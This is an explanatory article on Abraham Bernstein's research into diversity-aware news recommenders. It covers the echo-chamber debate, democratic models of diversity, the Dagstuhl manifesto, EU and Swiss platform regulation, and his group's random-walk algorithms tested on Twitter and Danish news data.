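# Abraham Bernstein's research on diversity in news recommendation and democracy

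## Why does Bernstein want news recommenders to aim for diversity?

A news recommender is software that selects and orders news articles for a reader. Newspapers, broadcasters and social media platforms use recommenders because they have far more articles than anyone can read. The selections affect what people learn about public affairs, and researchers in computer science, communication and media law study how recommenders could serve democratic debate as well as readers' tastes. Abraham Bernstein, a computer scientist at the University of Zurich, has argued since at least 2017 that recommenders should aim for exposure diversity, meaning variety in the topics, viewpoints or sources that a reader sees.

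Bernstein studied computer science at ETH Zurich and earned his doctorate at MIT's Sloan School of Management. The University of Zurich's *Vita/Bio* describes his research as based on both social science and computer science. He is a full professor of informatics and directs the Digital Society Initiative, a university-wide network of more than 180 faculty members who study how digital technology and society affect each other. The initiative's news pages (2026) still listed him as director in autumn 2026.

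Bernstein also no longer chairs the steering committee of NRP 77, a Swiss national research programme on digital transformation. According to idw's *National Research Programme* (2026), the programme ran 46 projects between 2020 and 2025 on a budget of 30 million Swiss francs and presented its results in May 2026. In *We need a culture for addressing AI errors*, an interview from the same month, Blöchlinger calls him its former chair, though some university profiles still list the post as current.

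### How a recommender can narrow the news

A recommender ranks a pool of candidate articles, ideally with the one that most interests the reader at the top. In *Recommenders with a mission*, Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020) describe two common ways of guessing which article that is. A content-based recommender picks articles whose topics or wording resemble what the reader has opened before, while a collaborative recommender picks articles liked by people with similar habits. Most state-of-the-art systems combine the two methods. Some also consider what is currently popular and which preferences users state themselves, according to the University of Zurich's *The role of news recommender systems in digital democracies*.

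Developers usually judge a news recommender by its accuracy, which is how well it predicts what a reader will click, read or like. They can hold back some of a reader's past clicks and check whether the recommender predicts them, or run it live and track the click rate.

Suppose a new reader opens two articles on ice hockey and one on pension reform. The recommender moves hockey up the list, so the next week she sees more hockey and less about pensions. Her clicks that week then look like evidence that pensions bore her. Vrijenhoek and colleagues call this a feedback loop of "more of the same". The loop also undermines the test of accuracy, because the software is predicting behaviour it helped to produce.

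### Bernstein's argument

In *Escaping the Echo Chamber*, presented at Delft in April 2024, Bernstein (2024) notes that critics often blame recommenders and social networks for echo chambers, where people mostly see news that fits their previous choices or those of similar users. Echo chambers may contribute to polarisation, which makes it harder for a society to promote tolerance, build consensus and reach compromises. He therefore proposes judging recommenders by measures of social cohesion as well, rather than optimising them for accuracy alone.

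The proposal leaves three problems to solve. The technical problem is how to build such a recommender. Bernstein's group uses random walks, which are series of random steps along the links between readers and articles. The social problem is whether the recommender has the effect its designers want, which only experiments on readers can show. The normative problem is what kind of diversity a democracy needs, and Bernstein says computer scientists have to work on it with other disciplines.

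He had sketched the idea years earlier for Swiss parliamentarians. The slides of Bernstein, in *Wie Bots und Algorithmen Demokratie machen* ("How bots and algorithms make democracy"), from March 2017, reduce an ordinary recommender to one term: the probability of recommending an article given the reader's observed preferences. An improved recommender adds two more:

P(recommendation | activities) = α₁ P(recommendation | preferences) + α₂ P(diversity | preferences) + α₃ P(disturbing | preferences)

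The vertical bar means "given", and each α is a weight. The German word for the last term, *störend*, can also mean disruptive or annoying. For example, suppose a hockey report scores 0.9 for preference, 0.1 for diversity and 0 for disturbance, while an essay criticizing the reader's own party scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4. If only preference counts, the hockey report ranks first, with 0.9 to the essay's 0.5. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the essay ranks first, with 0.54 to the report's 0.48, even though the reader's tastes haven't changed. Bernstein leaves open in his slides what the weights should be and who should set them.

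In an interview for a University of Zurich magazine (*AI for Society*), Victoria Watts asked Bernstein whether designing news recommenders for diversity is manipulation. He said no, arguing that every media outlet selects what it publishes and that regulators often require outlets, especially public broadcasters, to represent various viewpoints. He wants people to encounter balanced opinions so that they will "hopefully" acknowledge other views as valid.

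A recommender's choices are harder to scrutinise than a newspaper editor's. Everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same front page and can complain about its slant, but a personalised feed differs from reader to reader, and nobody can easily tell what the software left out of their own. In October 2025 Bernstein told the Swiss magazine *Netzwoche* that people follow algorithmic suggestions almost unconsciously, according to the University of Zurich's *AI in Focus*. In the 2026 interview with Blöchlinger he rejected "trust" as the right attitude to machines. He prefers "appropriate reliance", based on facts and experience with a system, and thinks people should be able to challenge its mistakes. That standard applies to recommenders that promote diversity without telling readers as well as to those that are designed to maximise clicks.

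### Do recommenders create echo chambers?

The evidence for the first step in Bernstein's argument is weaker than is commonly believed. In *Do not blame it on the algorithm* (2018), Judith Möller, Damian Trilling, Natali Helberger and a colleague simulated several kinds of recommender using articles and reader data from a large Dutch newspaper, and compared the results with the choices of human editors. All the recommenders produced a fairly diverse set of articles, on a par with the editors' selection, and recommendations based on a reader's history could even increase the variety of topics.

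That result may not apply to a platform that draws on millions of posts by anybody, because the recommenders chose only from one quality newspaper, whose editors had already decided what deserved coverage. The lists were also simulated, so we can't learn from them how real readers would change their habits over months of use.

Trilling's more recent summary is also mixed. In the European Research Council's *News beyond the echo chamber* (2025), he explains that some systems steer users towards a narrow set of topics and viewpoints while others broaden what they see. He worries most about platforms such as TikTok, where the next item depends very closely on what the user does. But most users don't accept every suggestion or limit themselves to a handful of topics.

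People also contribute to their own isolation. Michael Latzer, a communications scholar at Bernstein's university, told Gull and Nickl in *Selling our data soul* that people enter online echo chambers voluntarily and sometimes benefit from hearing others support their views. According to a post on Snurb (2026), the blog of the media researcher Axel Bruns, people very commonly meet opposing views in everyday life, and these encounters can themselves polarise them. If so, more diverse news could polarise some readers further, which would be a harder problem for Bernstein's argument than voluntary isolation.

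There is still a case for diversity, but it is a different one. Any recommender has to rank some stories above others, and ranking by predicted clicks is already a decision about which news matters. Lucien Heitz, Bernstein and colleagues argued in 2022 that recommenders optimised for preferences show people more of what they want to know, possibly at the expense of what they should know. This can happen to people who aren't in an echo chamber. A reader can see a mix of sport, business and politics and still miss the main argument against her side of a referendum. Möller and Helberger evidently saw no contradiction here, since both later co-wrote *Recommenders with a mission*, which proposes ways to measure diversity in the news.

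Whether diverse recommendations reduce polarisation depends on how diverse news affects readers, which Bernstein's group tested with a Swiss news app. Another post on Snurb describes the risk that people with varied news diets gain most from diversity recommenders, while others find them patronising. However, Trilling's team has shown in experiments that a recommender can gently widen the range of news people read without alienating them.

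### Four democracies, four feeds

A publisher that aims for diversity still has to say which kind. Computer scientists often measure how much the items in a list differ from one another. Vrijenhoek and colleagues illustrate this with a search for "orange", which should return the colour, the fruit, the telecom company and the Dutch royal family. This measure also works for music or online dating, but it offers no basis for deciding which differences citizens need more than others. Normative diversity instead starts with a stated view of what news should do for democracy.

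Helberger, a media-law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, distinguished four such views. Under the liberal model, citizens know best what they need, so a recommender should match their interests and preferred style. It should inform them about prominent issues, especially around elections, but a feed of celebrity news is acceptable if they have chosen it. Under the participatory model, citizens play an active part in the community, so everyone should see the same important topics, though in articles that suit their abilities, and the selection should reflect the prevalent voices in society.

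In the deliberative model, people form their opinions by comparing arguments, including ones they dislike, rather than starting with fixed views. The recommender should therefore give opposing views equal room and favour a calm, impartial tone. Helberger's critical model is based on the suspicion that calm debate suits people who already have power, so the recommender should give prominence to marginalised groups and allow anger, provocation and personal stories.

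One example is the Swiss referendum of November 2021 on the Covid-19 Act, in which voters decided on the legal basis for a certificate of vaccination, recovery or a negative test. The hypothetical reader in this example likes ice hockey and technology and rarely opens political news. The numbers below are only illustrative, since the models provide principles but no quotas.

| Model | Ten articles for the same reader |
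|---|---|
| Liberal | Eight on hockey and technology, one short guide to the vote, one on how the certificate app handles personal data |
| Participatory | Five on the vote, in plain language, with the main camps represented in proportion to their support and one warm portrait of a restaurant owner who has to check certificates; five on other public issues that every reader sees that day |
| Deliberative | Three arguing for the law, three arguing against it, three on its text, costs and medical background, one debate between the two sides |
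| Critical | Seven by or about people with little say in the campaign, such as foreign residents who cannot vote or a cleaner who has lost shifts; three on the official campaigns |

A standard measure of variety provides no basis for choosing between these lists. The liberal feed might even score highly, because hockey, gadgets and a referendum have little in common. The participatory and deliberative feeds look similar but divide the space by different rules. If 60 per cent of the public supports the law, proportional treatment gives its supporters more room than equal treatment does. Trilling told the European Research Council that elections raise the same difficulty, since parties could appear equally often, according to their polling, or according to their seats in parliament.

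Vrijenhoek and colleagues say that no model is inherently better and that media companies should choose one according to their mission. Bernstein's own statements are closest to the deliberative model. He told Watts that he wanted a space of differing viewpoints where dialogue and compromise become possible, and his group later published a study with "deliberative diversity" in its title.

### The agonism objection

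Some theorists think compromise is the wrong aim. Marijn Sax, in *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (2022), objects that research on news recommenders relies mostly on liberal and deliberative theory and neglects agonism, the view that democracy needs open conflict as well as consensus. Sax draws mainly on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who argues that modern democracies rest on both liberty and equality, and that no neutral formula can reconcile the two, so every settlement favours somebody. She adds that when a settlement is seen as the rational consensus, those who reject it look unreasonable and find it harder to contest the power behind it.

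Mouffe sets limits on conflict by separating antagonism, in which each side treats the other as an enemy to exclude or destroy, from agonism, in which opponents fight hard but accept each other as legitimate. Sax applies this distinction to the pandemic. An agonistic public sphere would have room for advocates of "zero covid", for people who wanted to reopen the economy despite more deaths, and for vaccination sceptics, including those who were passionate and hostile to the establishment. It would have no room for conspiratorial content that portrays those in power as criminals out to harm the population, because such content denies the other side's legitimacy.

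Helberger's critical model partly meets the objection, and Vrijenhoek and colleagues have proposed measures of minority voices and of emotional, provocative content. Sax welcomes these measures but warns against simply maximising them, because a feed full of provocation about vaccines or immigration could turn adversaries into enemies. One remedy would be to estimate how much provocation each reader can take before she starts to see opponents as illegitimate, but Sax concedes that nobody could yet do this reliably. Bernstein's 2017 formula has the same problem. Its "disturbing" term would let conflict into the feed, but the term's weight alone cannot distinguish a fierce opponent of the certificate from someone who calls for the health minister's arrest.

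Sax reports a reply to Mouffe from the media theorist Lincoln Dahlberg, who defends deliberation. Dahlberg argues that Mouffe reads Jürgen Habermas, the leading deliberative thinker, too narrowly, and that Habermas's theory can accommodate contestation and less rational styles of speech. This may answer Mouffe's objection to the theory, but it is less helpful for recommender software, because the criteria that Vrijenhoek and colleagues derive from the deliberative model include an "impartial and rational writing style". A recommender that followed this criterion would rank angry articles lower, even if Habermas's theory has room for them.

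Sax also doubts that better measures of content can be more than a partial solution. Agonism focuses on power, and a publisher that runs a recommender gains both power over what each reader sees and the data needed to influence them. Sax therefore asks whether outsiders can inspect and contest that power. Choosing different weights can't settle this question. In *Diversity in News Recommendation*, the manifesto from a workshop at Dagstuhl in Germany, Bernstein, de Vreese and colleagues (2021) call for a governance framework as well as public values in the software.

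## What did the Dagstuhl manifesto recommend, and what has happened since?

Bernstein organised the workshop that produced the manifesto with Claes de Vreese, Natali Helberger, Wolfgang Schulz and Katharina Zweig. From 24 to 29 November 2019, 22 researchers from computer science, communication, law and political science met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. According to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Diversity, Fairness, and Data-Driven Personalization in (News) Recommender System*, eight short talks gave them a common vocabulary. Small groups then discussed topics such as governance, data needs and the relation between fairness and diversity, and the participants drafted the manifesto together. Bernstein, de Vreese and colleagues (2020) first released it as a preprint, and the final version came out on 31 March 2021 with all 22 participants as authors.

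Until then, they argue, each discipline had mostly worked on diversity alone. Computer scientists knew how to make a list more varied but usually did so for commercial systems. Social scientists and lawyers knew more about why varied news matters and how it affects people.

### Why there is no single measure

Bernstein and colleagues treat diversity as "a means to an end". Varied news should help citizens inform themselves, debate public questions and live peacefully with people who think differently. Entertainment sites can have a different reason for variety. A video site may mix topics because it can't predict exactly what a viewer wants, so it needs less variety as its predictions improve. A news recommender would still have a reason to show a reader other stories even if it could predict her clicks perfectly.

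If diversity is a means to an end, the right kind of diversity depends on that end. The manifesto lists diversity of topics, perspectives, people who appear in the news, language, style and intended audience, and notes that some of these are hard to measure. As with Helberger's four models, each publisher has to choose, and the choice depends on its business model as well as its mission, so a newspaper and a social media platform could each defend a different measure.

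The manifesto also warns that maximising an arbitrary measure can fragment or polarise the news supply. In one invented example, the news covers 100 topics and the software counts how many of them appear in a reader's list of ten articles. It can get a perfect score by choosing ten topics at random for each reader, but two readers will then share only one topic on average. In another, the software scores articles about a new law from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for) and picks the two furthest apart. It will always choose the most extreme articles and never one proposing a compromise, which may make the two sides look more hostile than they are.

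Diversity also competes with other values. A reader who controls her own settings might ask for nothing but crime stories, and overriding her would limit her autonomy. To broaden her news diet, the software needs data about her habits, which affects her privacy. Publishers have to earn money and may not want to explain their software or let readers adjust it. The authors consider these conflicts under-researched and offer no formula for settling them. They suggest a default setting that nudges readers towards diversity but that readers can change. This respects the wishes of engaged readers, though whoever picks the default still decides for everyone who never opens the settings.

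### The five recommendations

The manifesto calls for social scientists and programmers to work together throughout the research, rather than for social scientists to supply a definition that programmers then implement, because turning a social concept into a number involves decisions that neither group can make well alone. It also recommends studies that follow readers over long periods and measure polarisation, radicalisation and publishers' finances as well as political knowledge.

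A **joint laboratory** would bring these researchers together with industry and regulators to develop "reference solutions" and put the results into practice. The manifesto notes that media companies have traditionally done little research and development of their own. It also recommends giving public broadcasters a mandate to build recommenders and share them.

The manifesto also proposes a **safe harbour for research on industry data**. It gives the example of a project that assesses whether news services show people a range of political positions. The researchers would need the articles, any existing labels of their political viewpoints, a representative record of what users opened or commented on, and data on exactly how the recommender presented the news. Without the presentation data, they couldn't tell whether a reader ignored an opposing article or never saw it. Several news organisations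 would have to supply data for the same period, which would have to be long enough that one extraordinary event didn't distort the results.

Reading histories are personal data and can reveal political opinions, so a publisher that shares them takes a legal risk. A safe harbour would set conditions under which sharing is clearly lawful. The manifesto proposes basing it on Article 40 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 40 lets organisations draft codes of conduct. Platforms and researchers would write the code together, specifying legal ways to share data and each side's responsibilities. After a formal procedure, the code would become binding for its field. Some studies, such as checks on how a recommender treats protected minorities, may need especially sensitive data, and for these the manifesto recommends a defined process to prevent misuse.

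The case for **public values in recommenders** starts from the view that recommendation extends the work of editors, so an outlet's software should serve its mission as well as clicks and short-term revenue. But an outlet that gives up clicks for diversity may lose readers to one that doesn't. The authors ask regulators and industry to prevent a "race to the bottom" but don't explain in detail how.

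For the **governance framework**, the authors reject applying broadcasting law directly to social media feeds. In many countries, this law obliges broadcasters to present the range of existing opinions as fully as possible. But a feed mixes journalism with other content that informs and entertains people, and it is unclear what exactly should be diverse, how far the duty should reach, and whether a feed can represent society's opinions at all. The authors prefer self-regulation. They recommend that legislators who do step in target specific obstacles, such as a monopoly or a lack of choice between recommenders.

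An outlet that defines diversity for itself and mostly polices itself can pick a measure on which it already does well. Outsiders can notice this only if they have data, so the argument against broadcasting-style rules depends heavily on the safe harbour.

### Data access and recommender rules in the EU

Platforms voluntarily gave less access to their data after the manifesto came out. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free data interface for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed its widely used transparency tool CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

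The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 now requires very large platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data, explain their algorithms to regulators and offer at least one recommender that doesn't rely on profiling users. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, adds that these companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to civic discourse and elections, and submit to independent audits. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. These duties overlap with what Bernstein and his co-authors wanted, but that doesn't show that the manifesto influenced the law.

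The DSA's rule on data access is also Article 40, but it requires platforms to provide access, whereas the proposed GDPR code relies on platforms and researchers reaching an agreement. According to DFN's *Infobrief Recht* (2025), researchers who meet the DSA's conditions can request details such as how often users saw a piece of content, how long they looked at it and which keywords the platform's algorithm assigned to it. These details are close to the presentation data in the manifesto's example.

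Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that the DSA never defines "data" and argues that platforms take advantage of this by offering aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. Aggregates can hide what diversity researchers want to know, such as whether individual users see both sides of a debate. Suppose a platform with a million users reports that 500,000 of them viewed an article supporting a new law and 500,000 viewed one opposing it. Half the users may have seen both articles and the other half neither, or every user may have seen only one. Only the second case is an echo chamber, but the totals are the same in both.

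Enforcement of the Digital Services Act is still under way. On 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its duties on transparency and researchers' access. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026) reports that X has six months to carry out the plan, which means until January 2027. Platforms also publish their risk assessments and audits every year. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found them so long and legalistic that their outlet built an AI search tool for them. Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), a set of notes on a keynote by the researcher Katrin Weller, describes Article 40 as helpful but imperfect and the benefits of the rules so far as somewhat unclear.

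Much of the manifesto's subject also falls outside the DSA. The Act's strictest duties apply only to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and about 25 platforms had that status by September 2026. A regional newspaper that personalises its home page is far too small, so researchers who want its click logs still need its consent. The Act does not require any recommender to be diverse, either. A platform could satisfy the rule on profiling by offering a list of the newest or most popular posts. This would give users a choice, as the manifesto recommended, but the list might be less varied than the personalised feed.

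### Swiss plans for platforms

Switzerland isn't an EU member and has no equivalent law yet. A federal report on artificial intelligence (SBFI, 2019) found no specific regulatory activity on AI in the mass media. The Federal Council, the Swiss government, ordered work on a platform law in April 2023 and opened a consultation on a draft on 29 October 2025. The draft mainly aims to strengthen users' rights, for example through more transparency when a platform removes content or blocks an account, according to the explanatory report from BAKOM, the federal communications office (*Erläuternder Bericht zur Eröffnung des Vernehmlassungsverfahrens*, 2025). It also includes data access for research bodies and civil society organisations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Council opened consultation on Federal Law on Communications Platforms*.

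Like the DSA, the draft covers only the largest services. Bär & Karrer's *Federal Council Launches Consultation on the Federal Act on Communication Platforms* (2025) puts the threshold at monthly use by 10 per cent of Swiss residents, or about 900,000 people. The University of Zurich's Digital Society Initiative argued in its consultation response that this is too narrow, since people need an easy way to report illegal content on platforms of any size. In a University of Fribourg newsletter, Hunkeler (2026) finds the planned sanctions similar to the EU's in form but different in substance, and asks whether the communications office would become legislator, supervisor and something close to a court.

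The consultation drew 214 responses, most of them in favour. According to persoenlich.com's *Bundesrat will Jugendschutz ausbauen* (2026), 22 cantons supported the plan, while two cantons and three parties, including the right-wing SVP and the liberal FDP, opposed it. Some opponents feared for freedom of opinion and information. On 14 October 2026 the government decided to add protections for minors, including a ban on personalised advertising to them on large platforms. It wants a bill ready for parliament by the end of June 2027. In *Eine Wildwestinsel mitten in Europa*, a commentary in the weekly *WOZ*, Albisser (2026) prefers the plan to no regulation but complains that it leaves the tech companies' business models alone.

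### What Swiss newsrooms and readers think

Neither law tells newspapers how to recommend their own articles, so the manifesto's appeal to public values depends on publishers. Some have taken up similar ideas. The Finnish broadcaster Yle was developing a "public service algorithm" in 2024, according to the Austrian dossier *News-Recommender Systeme* (ALAIT, 2024). The best Swiss evidence comes from a University of Zurich factsheet on research by Eliza Mitova, Sina Blassnig, Frank Esser and colleagues in Zurich and Amsterdam. Bernstein wasn't on the team, although de Vreese was, and NRP 77, the programme whose steering committee Bernstein used to chair, funded the work. The project combined communication research with computer science, much as the manifesto recommends, but it was a three-year study rather than a joint laboratory.

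The team interviewed 36 experts at Swiss and Dutch media companies, including NZZ, Ringier and *Volkskrant*. Most of the companies were still planning recommenders or experimenting with them, and many interviewees doubted the concrete benefits. They insisted on keeping editorial control, but journalists rarely took a direct part in decisions about the software. One interviewee called journalists and IT people "different species". The project was due to run from 2021 to 2023, so the companies' use of recommenders may well have changed since.

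The researchers also ran a representative survey in Switzerland, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and Poland. People rated recommendations based on their own past reading slightly above those from journalists, but they preferred journalists to select political and local news. The team concludes that readers rate selection by journalists higher overall, which seems to conflict with the first result. The preference on political news matters more for a democracy than the overall rating.

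The more readers believed an outlet used recommenders, the less they trusted it. Recommenders may not be the cause, since people who already distrust an outlet may suspect it of using algorithms. Respondents also often guessed wrong, underestimating use by subscription newspapers and overestimating it at online-only outlets. They wanted varied viewpoints and topics, but cared slightly more about transparency and control. Labelling recommendations gives readers the openness they ask for, but it could also reduce trust among those who hadn't realised the outlet used an algorithm. Bernstein and colleagues cite evidence that transparency builds trust more reliably when readers also get control over the software, though Swiss respondents cared less about control than those in the other four countries.

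## How do his group's algorithms diversify the news?

The Dagstuhl manifesto calls on publishers to build public values into their recommenders but leaves the programming to others. Bernstein's group has been developing algorithms for this since at least 2015, mostly using random walks. Its early algorithm RP3-beta moves little-read items up the list. Later versions take political positions into account, and the newest lets editors set each kind of article's share of the list.

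### Walking from reader to reader

A random-walk recommender represents a news site as a network that links each reader to every article she has opened. A three-step walk goes from a reader to one of those articles, then to someone who opened it, and finally to an article that person opened. At each step, the software picks one of the available links at random.

Suppose Ana has read a hockey report and an article on pensions. Ben has read the same hockey report and a story about a player's transfer. Carla has read the pension article, an essay on taxes and a report on nursing homes. A walk from Ana reaches the transfer story through the hockey report and Ben with a probability of ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5 per cent. It reaches the tax essay through the pension article and Carla with a probability of ½ × ½ × ⅓, or 8.3 per cent, and the nursing-home report has the same chance. All other walks end at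 articles Ana has already read. The software leaves those out and ranks the transfer story first.

The software needs no information about the articles' content. It can recommend a tax essay to Ana just because she and Carla share an interest in pensions. But articles with many readers have many links, so walks often end at stories that are already popular.

Christoffel, Paudel and colleagues (2015), in *Accurate, Diverse, and Scalable Recommendations with Random Walks*, corrected for this with RP3-beta. Bernstein was a co-author, as was Chris Newell of the BBC. *Alleviating the recommendation bias via rank aggregation* (2020) describes the correction as a simple re-ranking step, meaning that it reorders a list the recommender has already produced:

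score = p / n^β

Here p is the probability that a three-step walk ends at the article, n is the number of people who have read it, and β (beta) sets how much the score is reduced for popularity. For example, suppose a front-page story has 100 readers and a p of 0.30, while a local report has 4 readers and a p of 0.10. If β is 0, the scores equal the probabilities, so the front-page story ranks higher. If β is 0.5, the software divides each probability by the square root of the readership, which gives 0.30 / 10 = 0.03 for the front-page story and 0.10 / 2 = 0.05 for the local report. The local report ranks higher when β is above about 0.34.

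RP3-beta recommends more from the "long tail", the many items that few people choose. This differs from political diversity, because a little-read column may contain only views the reader already holds.

### Random walks with erasure

Paudel and Bernstein (2021), in *Random Walks with Erasure*, added political positions to the walk. They estimated a position for each article from the people who shared it on Twitter, rather than labelling whole outlets as left or right, because an outlet's articles can appeal to different camps. The *Daily Telegraph* backed Brexit, for instance, but Remain supporters liked to share its report that Nigel Farage had called the promise of £350 million for the health service a mistake.

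Their model assumes that people mostly share things close to their own position on a single left–right line:

P(user shares item) = σ(a + b − (θ − ψ)²)

The user's position is θ and the item's is ψ. The terms a and b account for differences in how active users are and how popular items are, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If a and b are zero, the probability that a user shares an item is 0.5 when the item is at her own position and about 0.02 when it is two units away. The software searches for the positions that best explain who shared what. It combines links with retweets of prominent accounts, so nobody has to label articles or users by hand.

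For politicians and other prominent accounts, the results correlated with an earlier researcher's estimates at 0.93 in the United States, 0.64 in Germany and 0.50 in the United Kingdom, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Paudel and Bernstein attribute the low British figure to Brexit, which divided people within the usual parties. Their model put two Conservatives who campaigned for Remain on the left, among most of the Labour politicians. That placement may be useful for recommending articles about Brexit, but a single scale can't show a person's views on both Europe and taxes.

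The recommender then runs three-step walks as before, but erases some of them when they reach an article. Each pair of reader and article has an erasure probability, q. Erased walks start again from the reader, and the software repeats this until few erased walks are left. Suppose 60 of 100 walks reach an article with a q of 0.9 and 40 reach one with a q of 0.5. In the first round, 6 and 20 walks survive. The other 74 start again and split in the same proportions, so the second article ends up with about 77 of the 100 walks, up from 40.

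The recommender favours different articles depending on how the designer sets q. In the long-tail version, q rises with an article's popularity, and a share of 1/n^β of the walks survives. Without further tuning, this version ranks articles in the same order as RP3-beta.

In the political version, the software erases most walks that end on the reader's own side; the tests used a q of 0.9. For articles on the other side, q equals the similarity between the article's position and the reader's. On a line from −2 to +2, a reader at −0.5 has a similarity of 0.75 with an article at +0.5 and of 0.5 with one at +1.5, so the more distant article loses fewer walks. This is odd, because Paudel and Bernstein wanted to recommend views that differ from the reader's without being too far away. They rely on the network to keep out views that are too distant, since a three-step walk can reach an opposing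 article only if somebody shared both that article and something the reader shared. They call such connections bridges and admit that the method may work poorly where there are none. One remedy they suggest is to limit how far the recommendations may go.

They tested the method on tweets about the Brexit referendum, the 2016 US election and the 2017 German election, hiding 30 per cent of each active user's shares. The political version produced the widest range of positions among the top ten items in five of six datasets. For links shared during the US election, its average range was 2.15, compared with 2.00 for plain walks and 1.73 for RP3-beta. It did worse than RP3-beta only on the smallest dataset, German links.

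The wider range reduced accuracy only slightly. Paudel and Bernstein measured this by AUC, the probability that a recommender ranks an item the user chose above one she didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On the US links, the political version scored 0.91, the same as plain walks. The long-tail version, tested on films and restaurants, matched RP3-beta's AUC but recommended more popular items.

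A list with one far-right item and nine left-wing ones would also have a wide range, so range alone is weak evidence of balance. More convincingly, in the US retweet data the older methods recommended mostly accounts from the two extremes, while the new one included more from the middle. However, no user saw these lists, and the same kind of data would be hard to collect again because Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023.

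### D-RDW: editors choose the mix

Neither algorithm lets an editor ask for, say, equal coverage of government and opposition. *D-RDW* (Li, Heitz and colleagues, 2025), which Bernstein also co-authored, added this control. The name stands for diversity-driven random walks. Editors set a normative target distribution, the share of each kind of article they want in a list. In an example from *Informfully Recommenders* (Heitz, Li and colleagues, 2025), they might give two parties 50 mentions each.

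D-RDW works in three stages. It first builds the network of readers and articles. A newly published article has no readers, so no walk could reach it. The software therefore links it to everyone who read the three existing articles with the most similar text.

In the second stage, the software runs three-step walks, removes articles the reader has already seen and selects a list that fits the target. Li and colleagues use the example of 20 articles, of which 15 must be political and 10 positive in tone. Each candidate i has a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the article goes into the list and 0 if it doesn't. Pᵢ is 1 for a political article and Sᵢ is 1 for a positive one. The selection has to satisfy three equations:

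- Σ xᵢ = 20
- Σ Pᵢxᵢ = 15
- Σ Sᵢxᵢ = 10

An article can count towards both targets. For example, one list that meets both has 7 positive political articles, 8 other political articles, 3 positive articles on other subjects and 2 that are neither political nor positive. If several lists meet the targets, the software picks the one with the highest total walk probability, so the reader's habits still affect the selection. An editor could replace walk probability with another measure, such as how recent each article is.

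Sometimes no list of 20 articles meets the required proportions, for example on a day with little positive news. The software then tries 19 articles, then 18, and so on, keeping the same proportions. A list of 16 would need 12 political and 8 positive articles. The software can also lengthen the walks by two steps at a time to reach more candidates. If it still can't fill the list, it adds randomly chosen articles.

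The third stage orders the articles, usually by walk probability. An optional step spreads the categories out so that the political articles don't all appear together.

Many diverse recommenders only re-rank a short list from a model built for accuracy, and that list may not contain the articles editors want. In the Danish data that Li and colleagues used, 0.88 per cent of articles mentioned only opposition parties. A random list of 50 candidates would probably contain none of these, and re-ranking could not add one. D-RDW avoids this problem by applying the editors' target to all the articles its random walks reach.

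### How to score a diverse list

To test D-RDW, Li and colleagues needed to measure diversity as well as accuracy. The Gini coefficient shows how unevenly a list is split between groups. It is 0 if every group has the same share and 1 if a single group makes up the whole list. Intra-list distance is the average difference between pairs of articles. If a list has 4 negative, 6 somewhat negative, 6 somewhat positive and 4 positive articles, 148 of its 190 possible pairs differ in tone, which gives a distance of 0.779.

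Neither number shows whether a list differs from what the newspaper published or from what other people see. For this Li and colleagues used RADio, a set of measures that Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024), in *RADio*, derived from Helberger's models of democracy. Each measure compares two sets of shares, P and Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)), where M = (P + Q)/2

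The score is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For example, if 20 per cent of a newspaper's articles mention a party but 60 per cent of those in a reader's list do, the score is about 0.35. RADio can also give more weight to articles near the top of the list, but the group didn't use this option in its tests.

| RADio measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Topics or reading difficulty in the list and in the reader's own history |
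| Fragmentation | News stories in one reader's list and in another's |
| Activation | Emotional tone of the list and of all available articles |
| Representation | Political viewpoints or parties in the list and in all available articles |
| Alternative voices | Minority and majority voices in the list and in all available articles |

*Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) stresses that no score is good or bad in itself. High fragmentation suits a liberal recommender, which follows individual tastes, but not a deliberative one, which needs readers to know about the same events.

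### The Danish test

Li and colleagues tested D-RDW on data from the Danish tabloid *Ekstra Bladet*, with 15,339 users and more than 4,400 articles to choose from. They compared it with older random walks and three neural models, which learn to predict clicks from article texts and reading histories. They also re-ranked the neural models' lists to meet the same target. One re-ranker, greedy KL, adds articles one by one, each bringing the list closer to the desired shares.

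The target was meant to represent the deliberative model. Each list of 20 had to include 4 negative, 6 somewhat negative, 6 somewhat positive and 4 positive articles. Three articles had to mention government parties, 3 opposition parties, 3 both, 3 independent or foreign parties, and 8 no party.

| Method | Tone (Gini) | Party (Gini) | Fragmentation | Alternative voices | Training energy (watt-seconds) | AUC |
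|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target for the list | 0.133 | 0.250 | – | – | – | – |
| D-RDW | 0.133 | 0.250 | 0.394 | 0.107 | 2.81 | 0.554 |
| Walks with erasure (long-tail) | 0.802 | 0.842 | 0.443 | 0.100 | 3.15 | 0.554 |
| RP3-beta | 0.755 | 0.856 | 0.582 | 0.080 | 2.75 | 0.565 |
| Neural models | 0.544–0.645 | 0.874–0.880 | 0.610–0.632 | 0.060–0.063 | 327–523 | 0.549–0.564 |
| Neural models with greedy KL | 0.133 | 0.250 | 0.589–0.612 | 0.091–0.108 | 327–523 | – |
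| Random choice | 0.634 | 0.873 | 0.705 | 0.054 | – | 0.500 |

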